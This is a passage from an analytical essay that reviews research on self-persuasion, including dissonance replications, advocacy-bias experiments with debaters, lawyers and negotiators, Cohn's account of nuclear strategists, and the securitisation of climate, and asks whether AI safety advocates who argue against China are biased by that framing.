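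Earlier reviews gave larger estimates. A 2014 meta-analysis of counterattitudinal advocacy studies by Kim and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.248. Vaidis and colleagues convert this to a d of 0.51, about twice the 0.26 they found for their own essay task. A 2011 meta-analysis put the effect at 0.81. The earlier studies were small, which probably explains much of the gap. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) collected about 100 of them and found an average of 17 people per group. A study needs about 86 per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.43, which is typical of social psychology, and none of the earlier studies had that many. Small studies sometimes find large effects by chance, and if journals mostly publish positive results, reviews of those studies will overestimate the effect. For a single short essay, 0.26 is therefore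 the better estimate.

### Why the missing effect of choice matters

The replication weakened the dissonance account more than it weakened the claim that arguing shifts views. Several theories predict that shift, so finding it again does not favor dissonance. The evidence for dissonance in particular was the effect of choice, which had seemed to show that people changed their minds because they had no excuse for what they had written. That effect did not appear in the replication, which was by far the largest test.

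Bem's theory has the same difficulty. An onlooker would learn less about the opinions of a student who was following instructions than about those of a volunteer. If people judge their own opinions as an onlooker would, they should also change them less when they have no choice. One-sided search fits both results, because a student who spends five minutes thinking of reasons to raise fees finds the same reasons whether or not they chose the task. But Vaidis and colleagues did not test this directly. They had raters score how persuasive the arguments were, and left it to later researchers to test whether students with better arguments changed their opinions more.

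The results still partly support the dissonance account. Students who argued for the policy felt more conflicted while writing than those in the neutral group (d of about 0.6), and neither self-perception nor one-sided search requires this conflict. Festinger's original theory was also more about inconsistency than about choice. Sleegers told the Association for Psychological Science that the effect of the essay "tends to support the core hypothesis of cognitive dissonance theory" (*Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*).

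Discomfort doesn't seem to have driven the change, though. Among students who freely argued for the policy, those who reported more discomfort ended up less favourable to it. Accounting for discomfort also did not shrink the difference between the essay groups. This evidence isn't conclusive, since the students rated their feelings only after giving their opinions, and changing their minds might already have made them feel better.

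Students who had a good excuse for arguing a position changed their opinions as much as the volunteers did. The old account was more reassuring for people who work in Washington. It implied that a junior researcher whose director assigns her a memo on Chinese military AI could write it and keep her own opinion, because the assignment gives her an excellent excuse for writing it.

### The dispute over the replication

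Dissonance researchers Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones objected that students in the low-choice group had felt too free. Their average rating of how free they felt was 4.44, close to the middle of the scale. If that was enough freedom to make them feel responsible for their essays, both groups would have experienced dissonance, and the experiment would not have tested what it was meant to test.

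This is a serious objection, but Sleegers and colleagues found nine earlier studies in which the low-choice group felt even freer, and the researchers still interpreted those results as support for the theory. The reminder also raised the students' sense of freedom by about two points. If freedom matters by degrees, a gap that large should have had some effect on their opinions. The objection is stronger if freedom matters only up to a threshold, but dissonance researchers have never agreed on whether it does.

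Another group of critics, Pauer and colleagues (2024), reanalysed the data in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*. They compared students by how free they said they had felt, rather than by the groups the experimenters had created. Students who argued for the unpopular policy moved towards it only if they reported a lot of freedom. If this is right, a think-tank director who chooses the organisation's message is more likely to come to believe it than a fellow who follows it.

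Nobody assigned students to feel free, so the reanalysis can't show that feeling free causes people to change their minds. A student who strongly opposes higher fees might feel trapped by the task and also refuse to change her mind, in which case her strong opinion would explain both. Sleegers and colleagues also point out that the relationship was reversed in the neutral group, which dissonance theory doesn't obviously explain. The reanalysis is still a good reason to run a better experiment on choice.

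Among their smaller criticisms, the Harmon-Joneses suggested that masks and other pandemic precautions might have given students something else to blame for their discomfort, that a short task before the essay might have made the issue feel less important, and that the essays might have been too long. They also thought an experimenter in one training video seemed nervous. Sleegers and colleagues answer that if the pandemic had distracted students, it should have removed the essay's effect too. They add that dissonance would rarely occur in ordinary life if a brief task beforehand were enough to remove it, because people are almost always doing something.

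Whatever the reason, students who spent a few minutes arguing for something they disliked came to dislike it slightly less. This is the finding that matters most here, and none of the critics' points undermines it.

### When an incentive is enough

People may not have to argue for a side for their beliefs to become biased. Melnikoff and Strohminger (2020), in *The Automatic Influence of Advocacy on Lawyers and Novices*, ran ten experiments with 3,104 people and found that an incentive to take a side was enough.

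In their first experiment, participants read about Harrison, a finance chief on trial for embezzling $1.5 million. Some learned that he was guilty, and others that hackers had framed him. The researchers then randomly made each participant his prosecutor or his defence attorney in a simple computer game, with $10 bonuses for the best players. Participants also considered good and bad things Harrison had done, such as returning extra change to a cashier or stealing a bicycle, and decided whether each came from his true self.

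Defence attorneys attributed about 77% of Harrison's good deeds to his true self, compared with 48% for prosecutors. For his bad deeds, the figures were 33% for defence attorneys and 69% for prosecutors. The roles had this effect whether people knew he was innocent or knew he was guilty.

The second experiment helps separate the effect of what people say from the effect of what they are trying to achieve. Some participants acted as interrogators, who had to get Harrison jailed by befriending him, making him feel less ashamed and coaxing out a confession. Others acted as his attorneys, who had to frighten him into silence and make him more ashamed. The interrogators ended up thinking worse of him, and attributed 81% of his bad deeds to his true self, compared with 70% among the attorneys. If people simply came to believe their own words, the interrogators should have thought better of him.

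In that experiment, beliefs followed the goal rather than the tone of the words. An advocate who uses hawkish language to slow AI down everywhere might find this reassuring, because her goal isn't a hawk's goal. But if she wants chip controls, whatever her reason, she may still be drawn to believe that China is racing and that its victory would be terrible, because those beliefs support the case for controls.

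In their third experiment, Melnikoff and Strohminger tried to stop the bias by telling participants that their role might distort their judgement and that they had to be accurate to win. Defence attorneys still saw Harrison's good deeds as more typical of him than his bad ones, by 1.5 points on the rating scale, while prosecutors saw no difference. In the first experiment, the gap between the two roles had been about 3 points. The warning may have helped, although the two experiments differed in other ways.

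Knowing an advocate's job did not have the same effect as expecting to do it. In the fourth experiment, everybody knew that Harrison was innocent and learned the prosecutor's rules, but only some expected to play. Those who would never play thought his good deeds reflected him better than his bad ones, by 6.8 to 5.6, while the future prosecutors rated the two about equally. In the sixth experiment, the researchers collected every measure before anyone had advocated, so any difference between the roles could come only from the incentive.

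For their last two experiments, Melnikoff and Strohminger recruited practising lawyers, who are trained to keep their private judgement separate from their client's case. The lawyers imagined that they represented either a chemical company or the former employee it was suing for publishing trade secrets. In one experiment, they described what would be most fulfilling about the work, then judged the case without arguing it. In the other, they could enter a lottery for $200 by correctly guessing whether the former employee had stolen the secrets. The lawyers showed the bias too. In *Extension*, Spamann (2020) reports that law students also grow more confident in their own side's case within 40 minutes of receiving it.

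These results make it harder for advocates to rely on knowing that they are only making a case, because the lawyers knew that too. One limit of the experiments is that the researchers excluded 593 people (16%) for failing attention checks, as Melnikoff (2020) records in *Reporting Summary*. This is a reasonable precaution, but if people in one role failed more often, the remaining groups would be less comparable. More importantly, participants were judging a stranger they had met on a screen minutes earlier. Many AI safety advocates have feared losing control of AI for years, and that belief is probably harder to change. Their opinions of the Chinese leadership may be less firmly held, like the participants' opinions of Harrison.

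### Arguing for one's own side

Most of these experiments make people argue for something they reject, or give them a side at random, whereas advocates usually choose their cause because they believe in it. In *Pro-attitudinal advocacy, depolarization, and communicative intentions*, Abeywickrama (2020) studied what happens when people argue for what they already think. Some become more extreme, as one might expect when people rehearse familiar reasons and perhaps find new ones, but this depends on how they argue and how well they think it went.

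In *Why Moral Advocacy Leads to Polarization and Proselytization*, Abeywickrama, Rhee and colleagues asked people to defend their opinions with either moral or practical reasons. In a study of 218 people, those who expressed more moral values, such as loyalty, fairness and the prevention of harm, tended to become more extreme in their views. In another study, of 115 people, those who expressed more of these values tended to be keener to win others over. A speech about defending the free world from an authoritarian rival appeals to loyalty and the prevention of harm much more than a memo on lithography machines does. If the finding applies to AI policy, giving the speech is more likely to harden a person's views than writing the memo.

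This evidence is too weak to rely on heavily. The limitations Abeywickrama lists include a failure to replicate the link between moral expression and extremity, the lack of a control group, and the difficulty of inferring causes. People who already feel strongly about an issue may simply use more moral language.

People can also become less extreme after arguing for their own side. In the two studies reported in *Meta-Cognition Predicts Attitude Depolarization and Intentions to Engage With the Opposition*, with 276 and 495 people, this tended to happen to participants who had little confidence in their own arguments. Confidence also predicted whether participants intended to talk to people who disagreed. These relationships depended on how much participants enjoyed thinking hard, but not on whether their audience shared their opinion.

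This suggests another way working in Washington could change the beliefs of an advocate who never says anything she doesn't believe. Suppose she explains loss of control to a dozen offices, stumbles over the technical questions and leaves each meeting feeling she has made a poor case. Then she mentions Chinese chip smuggling, has clear facts to offer and feels she has done well. She might become a little less sure about loss of control and a little surer about China, even though how well she argues is poor evidence about either danger. No experiment has tested this in a policy setting.

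### A new reason for an old position

Many AI safety advocates kept their old position on chips and added China as a new reason for it, so they fit neither kind of experiment. The students who wrote about tuition fees had to take up a whole position they disliked, and Harrison's attorneys received a whole side of a case. Abeywickrama and colleagues' experiments are the closest match, because participants kept their position while the researchers varied the kind of reason participants gave for it. But the experiments measured how strongly participants held the position, not whether they had come to believe the reason.

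That omission matters because an advocate who supported chip controls from the start would show no drift in a survey about them. Any change would be in how much she fears a Chinese victory or how sure she is that China is racing. It would become visible only when she considered a policy that helps America race, such as a crash programme to build data centres.

The four mechanisms imply different outcomes for someone in her position. Dissonance should be weak, because she wants the controls and may sincerely think they would weaken China's army. It would be stronger if she told officials that America must reach superintelligence first while believing that nobody should build it. If she argues only from an official's premise, and says so, she isn't asserting anything she rejects. Self-perception could have more effect, because many people came to AI safety with firm opinions about AI but vague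 ones about China. After hearing herself testify about the Communist Party, such a person might conclude that she is somewhat hawkish on China.

One-sided search is probably the greatest risk. An advocate preparing a case for chip controls reads about smuggling, military procurement and surveillance, and has little reason to look for evidence that China's leaders are cautious or uninterested in superintelligence. She also lacks the student's motive to resist persuasion, because every alarming fact supports a policy she already likes. Much of what she finds may be true, so part of any change in her views would be reasonable, but the change would still be biased because she didn't look for opposing evidence.

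The same search would leave her other beliefs mostly unchanged, because she can argue for keeping chips out of China without arguing that rushing to build superintelligence is safe. The experiments therefore make it more plausible that advocates have come to fear a Chinese victory too much than that they have become complacent about accidents. That fear alone might not lead someone to support racing if they consider extinction by far the greatest loss, and one essay in the laboratory moved opinions by only about half a point.

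Researchers could run a direct test with people who already support chip controls because they fear losing control of AI. They would randomly assign a third to argue for the controls on safety grounds, a third to argue for them as a way to beat China, and a third to write about something else. Before the task and again several weeks later, everyone would answer questions about China's intentions, the harm a Chinese victory would do, the danger of accidents and the chances of an agreement. They would also say whether they supported measures useful only for racing China.

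The experiment would need several times as many people as there are Horizon fellows. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.26 between two groups requires about 230 people in each, or nearly 700 for three groups. Researchers would probably have to use sympathetic members of the public, who could write the same memo but would not have spent years among the people it was meant to persuade.

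## Field studies of debaters, law students and negotiators

Students who write one essay for a psychologist have little practice at persuading people and no stake in the result. Competitive debaters, trainee lawyers and negotiators are closer to policy advocates, and researchers have studied them in settings where they did not choose their side. This matters because a lobbyist who believes her case may have taken the job because she already believed it.

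### Debaters and the luck of the draw

At most international debating tournaments, the organisers announce a motion and pick two teams at random to argue for it and two to argue against it. The debaters have 15 minutes to prepare, without research, and then debate for about an hour in front of experienced judges. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, used this random assignment as an experiment at four tournaments, two in person and two online. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries on 19 motions. The debaters all knew that sides were assigned at random, so being given a side was no hint that it was right.

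The researchers measured debaters' factual beliefs, confidence and attitudes. For factual beliefs, debaters gave the probability that a statement favouring one side of the motion was true. For example, on a motion regretting the European Union's introduction of free movement, they estimated how likely it was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen area, Europe's passport-free zone. For confidence, they gave the probability that the side in favour would win at least half of the debates on the same motion in other rooms. Excluding their own room kept their belief in their own talent from affecting the answer. For attitudes, they divided up to €10 between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion, such as a group campaigning for free movement.

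Debaters had a reason to answer the first two kinds of question honestly, because they could win a prize. Their chance of winning it was

1 − (R − r/100)²

where r is the probability they reported, in per cent, and R is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Someone who really thinks a statement is 70% likely has a 79% chance of the prize if she says 70, but only a 75% chance if she exaggerates and says 90.

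Before anyone knew the motions, the people who would end up on opposite sides had the same factual beliefs on average. The table shows how far apart their beliefs were later. In every case, each side leaned towards the position it had to argue.

| Measure | Gap after 15 minutes' preparation | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs | 7.2 percentage points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence in the side's case | 5.9 points | 7.9 points (online only) |
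| Gift to charity (nine possible splits) | 0.10 of a step, possibly chance | 0.20 of a step |

Before the debate, opponents differed by 0.26 standard deviations in factual beliefs and 0.23 in confidence. The tuition-fee essays in 39 laboratories had a similar effect of 0.26, but that study compared the essay writers with a neutral group rather than with opponents. A gap between opponents combines two movements in opposite directions, so a typical debater moved by only three or four percentage points. Schwardmann and colleagues also collected seven earlier laboratory studies, whose effects averaged 0.87. They suspect that journals favoured striking results and that the experimenters picked topics on which people would be easy to sway.

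The evidence on attitudes is much weaker. *Self-Persuasion* (2019), an earlier version covering the first two tournaments, reported that debaters gave more to causes on their own side. When the researchers added the online tournaments, most of the effect they had measured before the debate disappeared. The charity question came last and was the most complicated, so debaters in a hurry may have answered it carelessly. The first result may also have been partly luck.

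### What an hour of debate and a bigger prize did

The debaters took in some of what their opponents said. At the online tournaments, the average number of arguments they could name for the other side rose from 2.8 to 3.5. But none of the three gaps changed by more than chance could explain. The study had a 79% chance of detecting a halving of the factual gap, so it could easily have missed a smaller fall. Online, about 80% of the factual gap left after the debate remained the next day, though the debaters had argued about something else in between.

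Debating did reduce disagreements that came from politics. Debaters whose left-right views matched the motion were 4.6 points more inclined to believe the facts that suited it before the debate, and 1.4 points more inclined afterwards. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that people had to keep defending their assigned side throughout the hour, and many were arguing against their own politics. If that is right, hearing counterarguments helps least with the beliefs people's jobs require them to defend.

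To test whether people would be more careful when mistakes cost more, the researchers randomly offered either €5 or €50 for accuracy at the online tournaments. The larger prize did not narrow the gap in factual beliefs, which was 7.5 points for €5 and 8.1 for €50. The gap in confidence fell from 9.0 points to 5.0, which could be chance but is a large enough drop that the larger prize may have reduced the bias. Judges who answered the same factual and confidence questions without having a side won the prize about 69% of the time, against 65% for debaters, so even with €50 at stake the bias cost debaters only about €2 per question.

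Debaters with more than the median years of experience had a factual gap of about 4 points, compared with 10 for the others, but their confidence was just as biased. Experience may not have caused the smaller gap, since less biased people may be more likely to stay in debating.

The effect varied a lot between motions. On the motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, the factual gap was more than three times the average, but confidence moved slightly opposite to the expected direction. Several other motions showed hardly any factual gap. These results therefore can't be used to estimate how far arguing about China would move an advocate's beliefs.

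The field studies give some support to one-sided search, the explanation from laboratory studies that seemed most worrying for advocates. Debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. In a statistical analysis, this imbalance accounted for 44% of the gap in confidence but only 14% of the gap in factual beliefs, so other causes probably contributed too.

There was also weak evidence that debaters got better marks when the side they drew matched their earlier beliefs. If the same is true in Washington, sincere hawks will be slightly more convincing advocates for chip controls and may do better in their careers. The movement would then become more hawkish through selection as well as self-persuasion.

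### Law students in their first 40 minutes

Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, studied 391 students at two leading American law schools. In groups of three, they held a mock Supreme Court hearing of an insider-trading case, with one student arguing for the government, one arguing for the defendant, and one playing a judge. Afterwards they predicted anonymously who would win. Of the students who argued for the government, 50% expected it to win, compared with 40% of the judges and 20% of those who argued for the defendant. Most had received their role no more than about 40 minutes earlier.

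The students' difference of 30 percentage points does not necessarily reflect a much larger effect on opinion than the debaters' 7, because the students had to name a winner, and a slight change of opinion can tip anyone who is nearly undecided. Spamann also points out that the result is consistent with 70% of the students having no bias at all.

In the last two semesters, a random half of the students read a reminder before making their prediction that their role had been an advocate's, along with a request for their opinion as "a neutral, sober observer". The gap was 26 points among students who saw the reminder and 31 among those who got their roles in class without seeing it. The reminder had no detectable benefit, but it may have worked better than it appeared to, because only 51 of the students who saw it had argued a side and the margin of error was 26 points either way.

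Students in the first class in the study received their roles five days in advance and had much more to read, but their gap was 29 points, about the same as everyone else's. Spamann also cites Zev Eigen and Yair Listokin, who found a similar bias in law students after a median of more than 30 hours on a case. The bias seems to arise quickly and then grow little, although nobody randomly assigned students to different amounts of time in a role.

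### Learning the facts before the role

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) tested whether it matters when people learn which side they are on. Pairs of students read the same 27 pages about a Texas motorcyclist who was suing a driver for $100,000. Each student privately guessed what a judge had awarded and named a fair settlement. The pair then had 30 minutes to settle, and for every five minutes without a deal, each side lost $5,000 of the experiment's money in legal fees. Some students learned their role before reading the case, and others only after they had read it and made their guesses.

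Knowing the roles first widened the gap between the two sides' guesses by about $25,500, according to figures that Schwardmann and colleagues compiled. That is large compared with the judge's award of $30,560, but it is partly built into the design, since a student can't slant a guess towards a role she doesn't have yet. The bargaining is better evidence, because by then everyone knew their role. Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, recounts that pairs who had known their roles from the start took longer to settle and failed to settle more often. The likely reason, which the economist David Autor gives in his lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), is that it is easier to take in information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate you have already made.

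In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment on computers. Again, fewer pairs settled when they knew their roles before reading, but the effect was much smaller. A Bayesian analysis, which weighs the evidence for rival explanations, mostly favored there being no effect. They still consider the replication a success because the effect was in the same direction as in the original. Learning one's role before reading may well matter, but probably less than the original experiment suggested.

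If it does matter, advocates who studied China before they had a policy to defend are better protected than those who first read about China to write a memo on chip controls. Many AI safety advocates may be in the second group.

### Remedies for the bias

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, used the motorcycle case again to test a simple remedy. They told 23 of 49 pairs of business students that people in disputes often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and asked them to write those weaknesses down. This reduced the average gap between the two sides' guesses from $21,783 to $4,676. Only one of these pairs failed to settle, compared with nine of the other 26.

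Writing the list seems to be essential. In earlier experiments, Babcock and Loewenstein only told people about the bias, and this made no difference. People expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. The bias also persisted in the debating community, even though experienced members knew about it. Judges at the online tournaments predicted a factual gap of 10.5 points, and the actual gap was 7.8.

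In *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, Stark and Milyavsky (2019) tested the exercise on 468 law students, who played the lawyers in the same case. Listing the weaknesses of their case reduced bias in the students' predictions but not in their views of what would be fair. By analogy, an advocate who lists the weaknesses of her case might correct her estimate of how close China is to catching up but remain just as sure that a Chinese victory would be intolerable, which is one of the two beliefs most likely to have drifted.

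The exercise may also work less well outside the classroom. Stark and Milyavsky describe a study of practising lawyers in which it did not reduce overconfidence about their real cases. The researchers thought people might resist correction more when they care about the outcome, and AI safety advocates usually care a great deal.

Telling people to be impartial does not stop them favouring their own side, even when they are still investigating and have not yet argued for it. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2013) describes an experiment in which people investigated a cheating case on behalf of either a university or the accused student. They were told to be fair and objective, but they still leaned towards the side they worked for. A think-tank researcher who tries to write a balanced report for an organisation with a known position is in much the same situation.

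Mark Schweizer tested a more promising idea in an experiment that Spamann mentions. Participants estimated each of the probabilities that went into a judgement, and then saw the conclusion calculated from their estimates. This eliminated the bias, at least among people who weren't lawyers and on a question of fact. An advocate could do the same with the four beliefs behind the case for racing, provided she wrote down her estimates before working out whether they supported it.

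### From a tournament to a policy career

No one in these experiments was a lobbyist, campaigner or legislator. There is some evidence from other careers, though in each case people had chosen their own work. Stark and Milyavsky cite a study of 2,000 civil trials in California, in which clients often did worse in court than if they had accepted a settlement offer. More experienced lawyers made this mistake as often as the rest. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania that also found self-serving judgements of fairness. Autor warns that the negotiators may have answered strategically.

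Strategy is a less likely explanation for some cases in finance that Schwardmann and colleagues discuss. Financial advisers invested their own money in the same underperforming funds they earned commission for selling. They evidently believed in these funds, but they may have done so before they took the job.

Policy advocates differ from debaters and law students in several ways that could change the size of the effect.

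| What is different about advocates | Likely effect on self-persuasion | Evidence from these studies |
|---|---|---|
| They argue the same side for years | Larger | Untested beyond a few weeks |
| They need their audience's goodwill | Larger | Untested; tournament judges are meant to be impartial |
| They mix socially with that audience | Larger | Untested |
| They seldom find out whether they were right | Larger | Untested |
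| They chose their cause | Unclear | Excluded on purpose, by assigning sides at random |
| They know their subject well | Smaller | Experienced debaters had a smaller factual gap but were equally biased in confidence |
| They meet strong counterarguments | Slightly smaller | An hour of them made little difference |
| They can prepare for the bias | Smaller, if they list weaknesses | Worked for students but not for practising lawyers |

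Because advocates choose their cause, they could be either more or less likely than debaters to come to believe what they argue. An advocate can tell herself that she took her side because it was right, while a debater can remind herself that she was assigned hers by a draw. But the advocate's views on AI are probably firmer than a student's views on the Schengen area, though her views on China may not be.

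The counterarguments that advocates meet may also fail to test the claim that China is racing. In a debate, the other side attacks whatever the speaker claims, whereas an advocate of chip controls in Washington mostly has to answer Nvidia and its allies, who say that America will win by selling chips to China. These opponents have no reason to ask whether China is racing at all, so she can rehearse her reply to them for years without anyone raising the question.

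The most important difference is probably that advocates keep arguing for the same side. Debaters argue for one side in the morning and may argue against a similar position in the afternoon, so some of their shifts should cancel out, while an advocate's would all be in the same direction. Suppose an advocate starts with the invented numbers from the beginning, where racing is worse because a × C is 8 and b × V is 4.8. She then comes to think that racing reduces the chance of a Chinese victory by another 3.6 points, which is half the debaters' factual gap. That would raise b × V only to about 6.2. A second shift of the same size would raise it to about 7.7, and a third would make racing look better. The law students' bias was no larger after five days than after 40 minutes, which suggests that such shifts may not accumulate. But none of the experiments followed anyone for more than a few weeks,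 and some advocates have been making the case about China since 2019.

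## Other groups that adopted the language of security

The experiments lasted weeks at most, but people in other fields adopted security language to be heard and have used it for years. Carol Cohn, a feminist scholar, lived among American nuclear strategists in the 1980s and described how using their vocabulary affected her thinking. Environmentalists began calling the environment a matter of national security at about the same time, and researchers have since studied what they gained by doing so.

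### A year among nuclear strategists

Cohn (1987) recounts in *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* that in the summer of 1984 she attended a two-week workshop on nuclear weapons for college teachers, where the lecturers' calm horrified her. She wanted to know how they could think that way, so she stayed for a year at the host university's centre for defence technology and arms control, attending lectures, arguing with analysts and interviewing graduate students. By the end, she was asking how she could think that way herself.

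At first she asked her questions in plain English. Even when the questions were well informed, the men answered as if she were ignorant or simple-minded, and she soon stopped asking them that way. When she used phrases like "escalation dominance", they drew her into long discussions, but she could no longer say some of what she had come to say. Anyone who mentioned "peace" sounded like a soft-headed activist, and the nearest expert term, "strategic stability", referred to a balance of weapons. Before long, even in her own thoughts, she had trouble holding on to her concerns. She could talk about nuclear weapons for days without thinking of the people they would burn, and the more she talked, the less nuclear war frightened her.

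Cohn gives several reasons for this. Learning the acronyms took up the attention she had meant to give to preventing war. Speaking the language fluently was fun and made the weapons feel under control. The vocabulary also described war only from the position of the people launching the missiles, not that of their victims.

Cohn's best example is a magazine article about a world in which each side has only single-warhead missiles. An attacker would need about two missiles to destroy one of the enemy's, so the article concluded that the aggressor would end up worse off than the victim. Yet the victim's country would have suffered roughly a thousand nuclear explosions, while the aggressor's was untouched. The conclusion made sense to Cohn only when she realised that the strategists were counting surviving weapons, not people. Debates about an AI race could go wrong in a similar way if people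 judge success by chips and months of lead, because neither measures whether anyone can control the systems.

Cohn also worried about how the analysts treated the Soviet Union. They couldn't be sure of Soviet intentions, so they planned for everything the Soviets were able to do. She thought that people who ask only what a rival can do soon assume the rival means to do it. An advocate who spends years counting China's chips could similarly slip from judging what China can do to believing that it is racing.

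This did not make Cohn a hawk. She says she never consciously believed that a "surgically clean" nuclear strike was possible, but she used arguments that assumed it was. She once spent a day or two excited about a new strategic case for promising never to use nuclear weapons first, then was aghast that she had been treating the moral case as insufficient. Another time she realized that two rival arms-control proposals both assumed a permanent conflict between the superpowers. She felt she had accomplished something until she remembered she had known this before she arrived.

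The change was mainly in which considerations came to mind. In terms of the earlier formula, she had stopped multiplying by the chance of catastrophe more than she had lowered her estimate of it. A survey could easily miss that kind of drift in an AI safety advocate, because a question about losing control of AI would remind them of what they had stopped thinking about.

### What one participant can establish

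Cohn's report is good evidence that this can happen to someone who expects it and tries to resist, but not of how often it happens. She had no measurements of her beliefs from before the workshop, and she already had ideas about language and militarism that shaped what she looked for. There is also a selection problem, because someone who learned the same vocabulary and felt no different would have had little reason to write an article about it. Cohn also regained her critical distance, and her critique of the strategists is now a standard text in university courses about nuclear weapons.

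Other newcomers told Cohn that they soon stopped noticing the language and came to believe it was not the real problem. Cohn treats their early shock as worth keeping. But they may have been right that the words mattered less than they first thought. If so, getting used to them was partly learning.

In *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited*, Larkin (2025), who is from a later generation than Cohn, describes reading Cohn as an undergraduate in 2016 and taking the vocabulary of nuclear strategy as a dare. Now a nuclear scholar, she has caught herself feeling frustrated with outsiders who recoil from the jargon, which she attributes to her own "indoctrination". Having read Cohn's warning did not prevent this, much as warnings alone did little for the students in the bargaining experiments. However, her account isn't independent evidence, because Cohn's article had taught her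 to describe her career in these terms. Larkin also says that the vast majority of people in the nuclear field want to reduce nuclear dangers, so the language doesn't seem to remove that aim, whatever its other effects.

Cohn thought critics had to either speak like experts or be ignored, but she doubted that speaking like an expert gave them much influence. She suspected that governments chose weapons for other reasons and used strategic theory to justify the choice afterwards. If so, a critic who masters the theory accepts the drawbacks of learning it and wins arguments that have little effect on policy. The chip bills give her suspicion some support, since their prospects changed between 2025 and 2026 while the argument about China did not.

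### Deudney's warning to environmentalists

As the Cold War ended, writers such as Lester Brown and Jessica Tuchman Mathews proposed widening the idea of national security to include environmental damage. Senator Al Gore called for a "strategic environment initiative". The political scientist Daniel Deudney objected to this widening in the journal *Millennium* in 1990 and in a shorter article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1991.

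He thought pollution and war had too little in common. Disease, old age and many other things kill people without being threats to security. Pollution crosses borders, and those who cause it often live in the same country as those it harms. Almost nobody damages the environment on purpose, as an army does when it attacks. Armies are also secretive and hierarchical, and they train people to destroy things. Repairing the environment requires changing how everybody farms, builds and disposes of waste.

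Deudney understood that the environmentalists wanted to borrow the urgency people feel about war, but he feared that other habits of national-security thinking would come with it. One is looking for a foreign enemy, so Americans might come to resent deforestation in Brazil more than their own. That would make treaties harder to reach. Urgency also fades, and it encourages crash programmes like the American synthetic-fuels plan of the 1970s, which he thought was a bad one. He considered wars over resources unlikely, since countries can usually buy what they need for less than it would cost to conquer it. But he warned that such wars would become more likely if governments came to expect them.

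In 1998 Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out a general theory of what happens when an issue is labelled a security matter, a process they called securitisation. *Security in Climate Change Discourse* (Hayes and Knox-Hayes, 2014) summarises it as a process that begins when someone with enough standing declares that something people value faces a threat to its existence. If the audience agrees, ordinary debate is reduced and power becomes more centralised. Leaders can then act quickly, keep secrets and take measures that people would not normally accept. The theory doesn't predict which measures leaders will take, and the advocates who raised the alarm may have little say in the choice. The paper also cites research which found that treating HIV/AIDS as a security matter gave security agencies more authority relative to civil society.

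### What climate advocates gained

The first wave of environmental-security arguments had some success. The Clinton administration set up environmental-security offices at the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the State Department, according to a Wilson Center report. Von Lucke's *The Securitisation of Climate Change in the United States* (2015), an analysis of congressional debates, concludes that security arguments also helped build support for the first climate treaties. But the Senate never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which would have bound the United States to cut emissions.

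A second wave began in the mid-2000s, and this time military figures were prominent. In 2007 a panel of retired generals and admirals convened by CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, called climate change "a serious threat to America's national security" (quoted in von Lucke 2014, *Counter Securitization or Slippery Slope*). Staff to the congressional sponsors of climate bills told Hayes and Knox-Hayes that they used security language deliberately because bills did better with it. One spoke of "tying the climate wagon to the energy security horse". Deudney had used almost the same image 17 years earlier, when he advised environmentalists to check the horse's temperament before hitching their wagon to it.

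The bills of 2009 and 2010 failed anyway. Von Lucke finds that the second wave barely changed American policy on emissions or treaties, but led to a great deal of planning in the defence sector, mostly for coping with a warmer climate. Security agencies took up the part of the problem that resembled their usual work. Congress later ordered the Pentagon, for example, to list the military bases most at risk.

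The European Union had stronger climate policies and used security language much less, but Hayes and Knox-Hayes attribute much of the difference to institutions. American advocates turned to security partly because a minority of senators could block their bills, so the comparison does not show that the framing caused the failure. However, The Wilson Quarterly's *A Greening of National Security?* summarises an argument by the political scientist Marc Levy, who suggested that plainer language can work better. He thought the United States may have responded so well to the damage to the ozone layer in the late 1980s because people saw it as a problem of health and chemicals.

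### Who changed their minds

Experiments on the public suggest that security framing changes who supports climate policy more than how many do. *How framing and crisis saliency can reshape political coalitions* (Lindahl, Engström et al., 2026) surveyed 12,325 people in six European countries about three energy policies. Half first read about the need for secure energy after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and half about floods and droughts. Average support was 4.79 out of 7 in the security group and 4.76 in the climate group, a difference that could easily be chance. But people who worried most about the climate were more supportive after reading about floods and droughts, while people who worried most about immigration or the economy were more supportive after reading about energy security.

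Americans show a similar split. In *Climate Change as a National Security Issue*, an argument about dependence on foreign energy made Republicans more favourable and Democrats less so. *How issue frames shape beliefs about the importance of climate change policy* reports no overall effect from security, human-rights or environmental arguments. An advocate might still accept losing some supporters to gain others if those she gains hold the deciding votes.

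The messenger also seems to matter. Motta, Ralston and Spindel (2021), in *A call to arms for climate change?*, gave about 1,700 Americans short opinion pieces to read. Among the most conservative, an estimated 38% of those who read a soldier's description of global warming as a security threat believed that humans cause it, compared with 16% of those who read about baseball. Their support for climate policies did not change. Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019), in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, found that the security message strengthened the belief that climate change threatens national security when it came from military leaders. When it came from climate scientists, people saw less of a threat, according to a summary of the experiment by The Center for Climate & Security (2019). AI researchers who talk about the Chinese army may have the same difficulty.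 These experiments, like those on AI messages, tested members of the public, not lawmakers.

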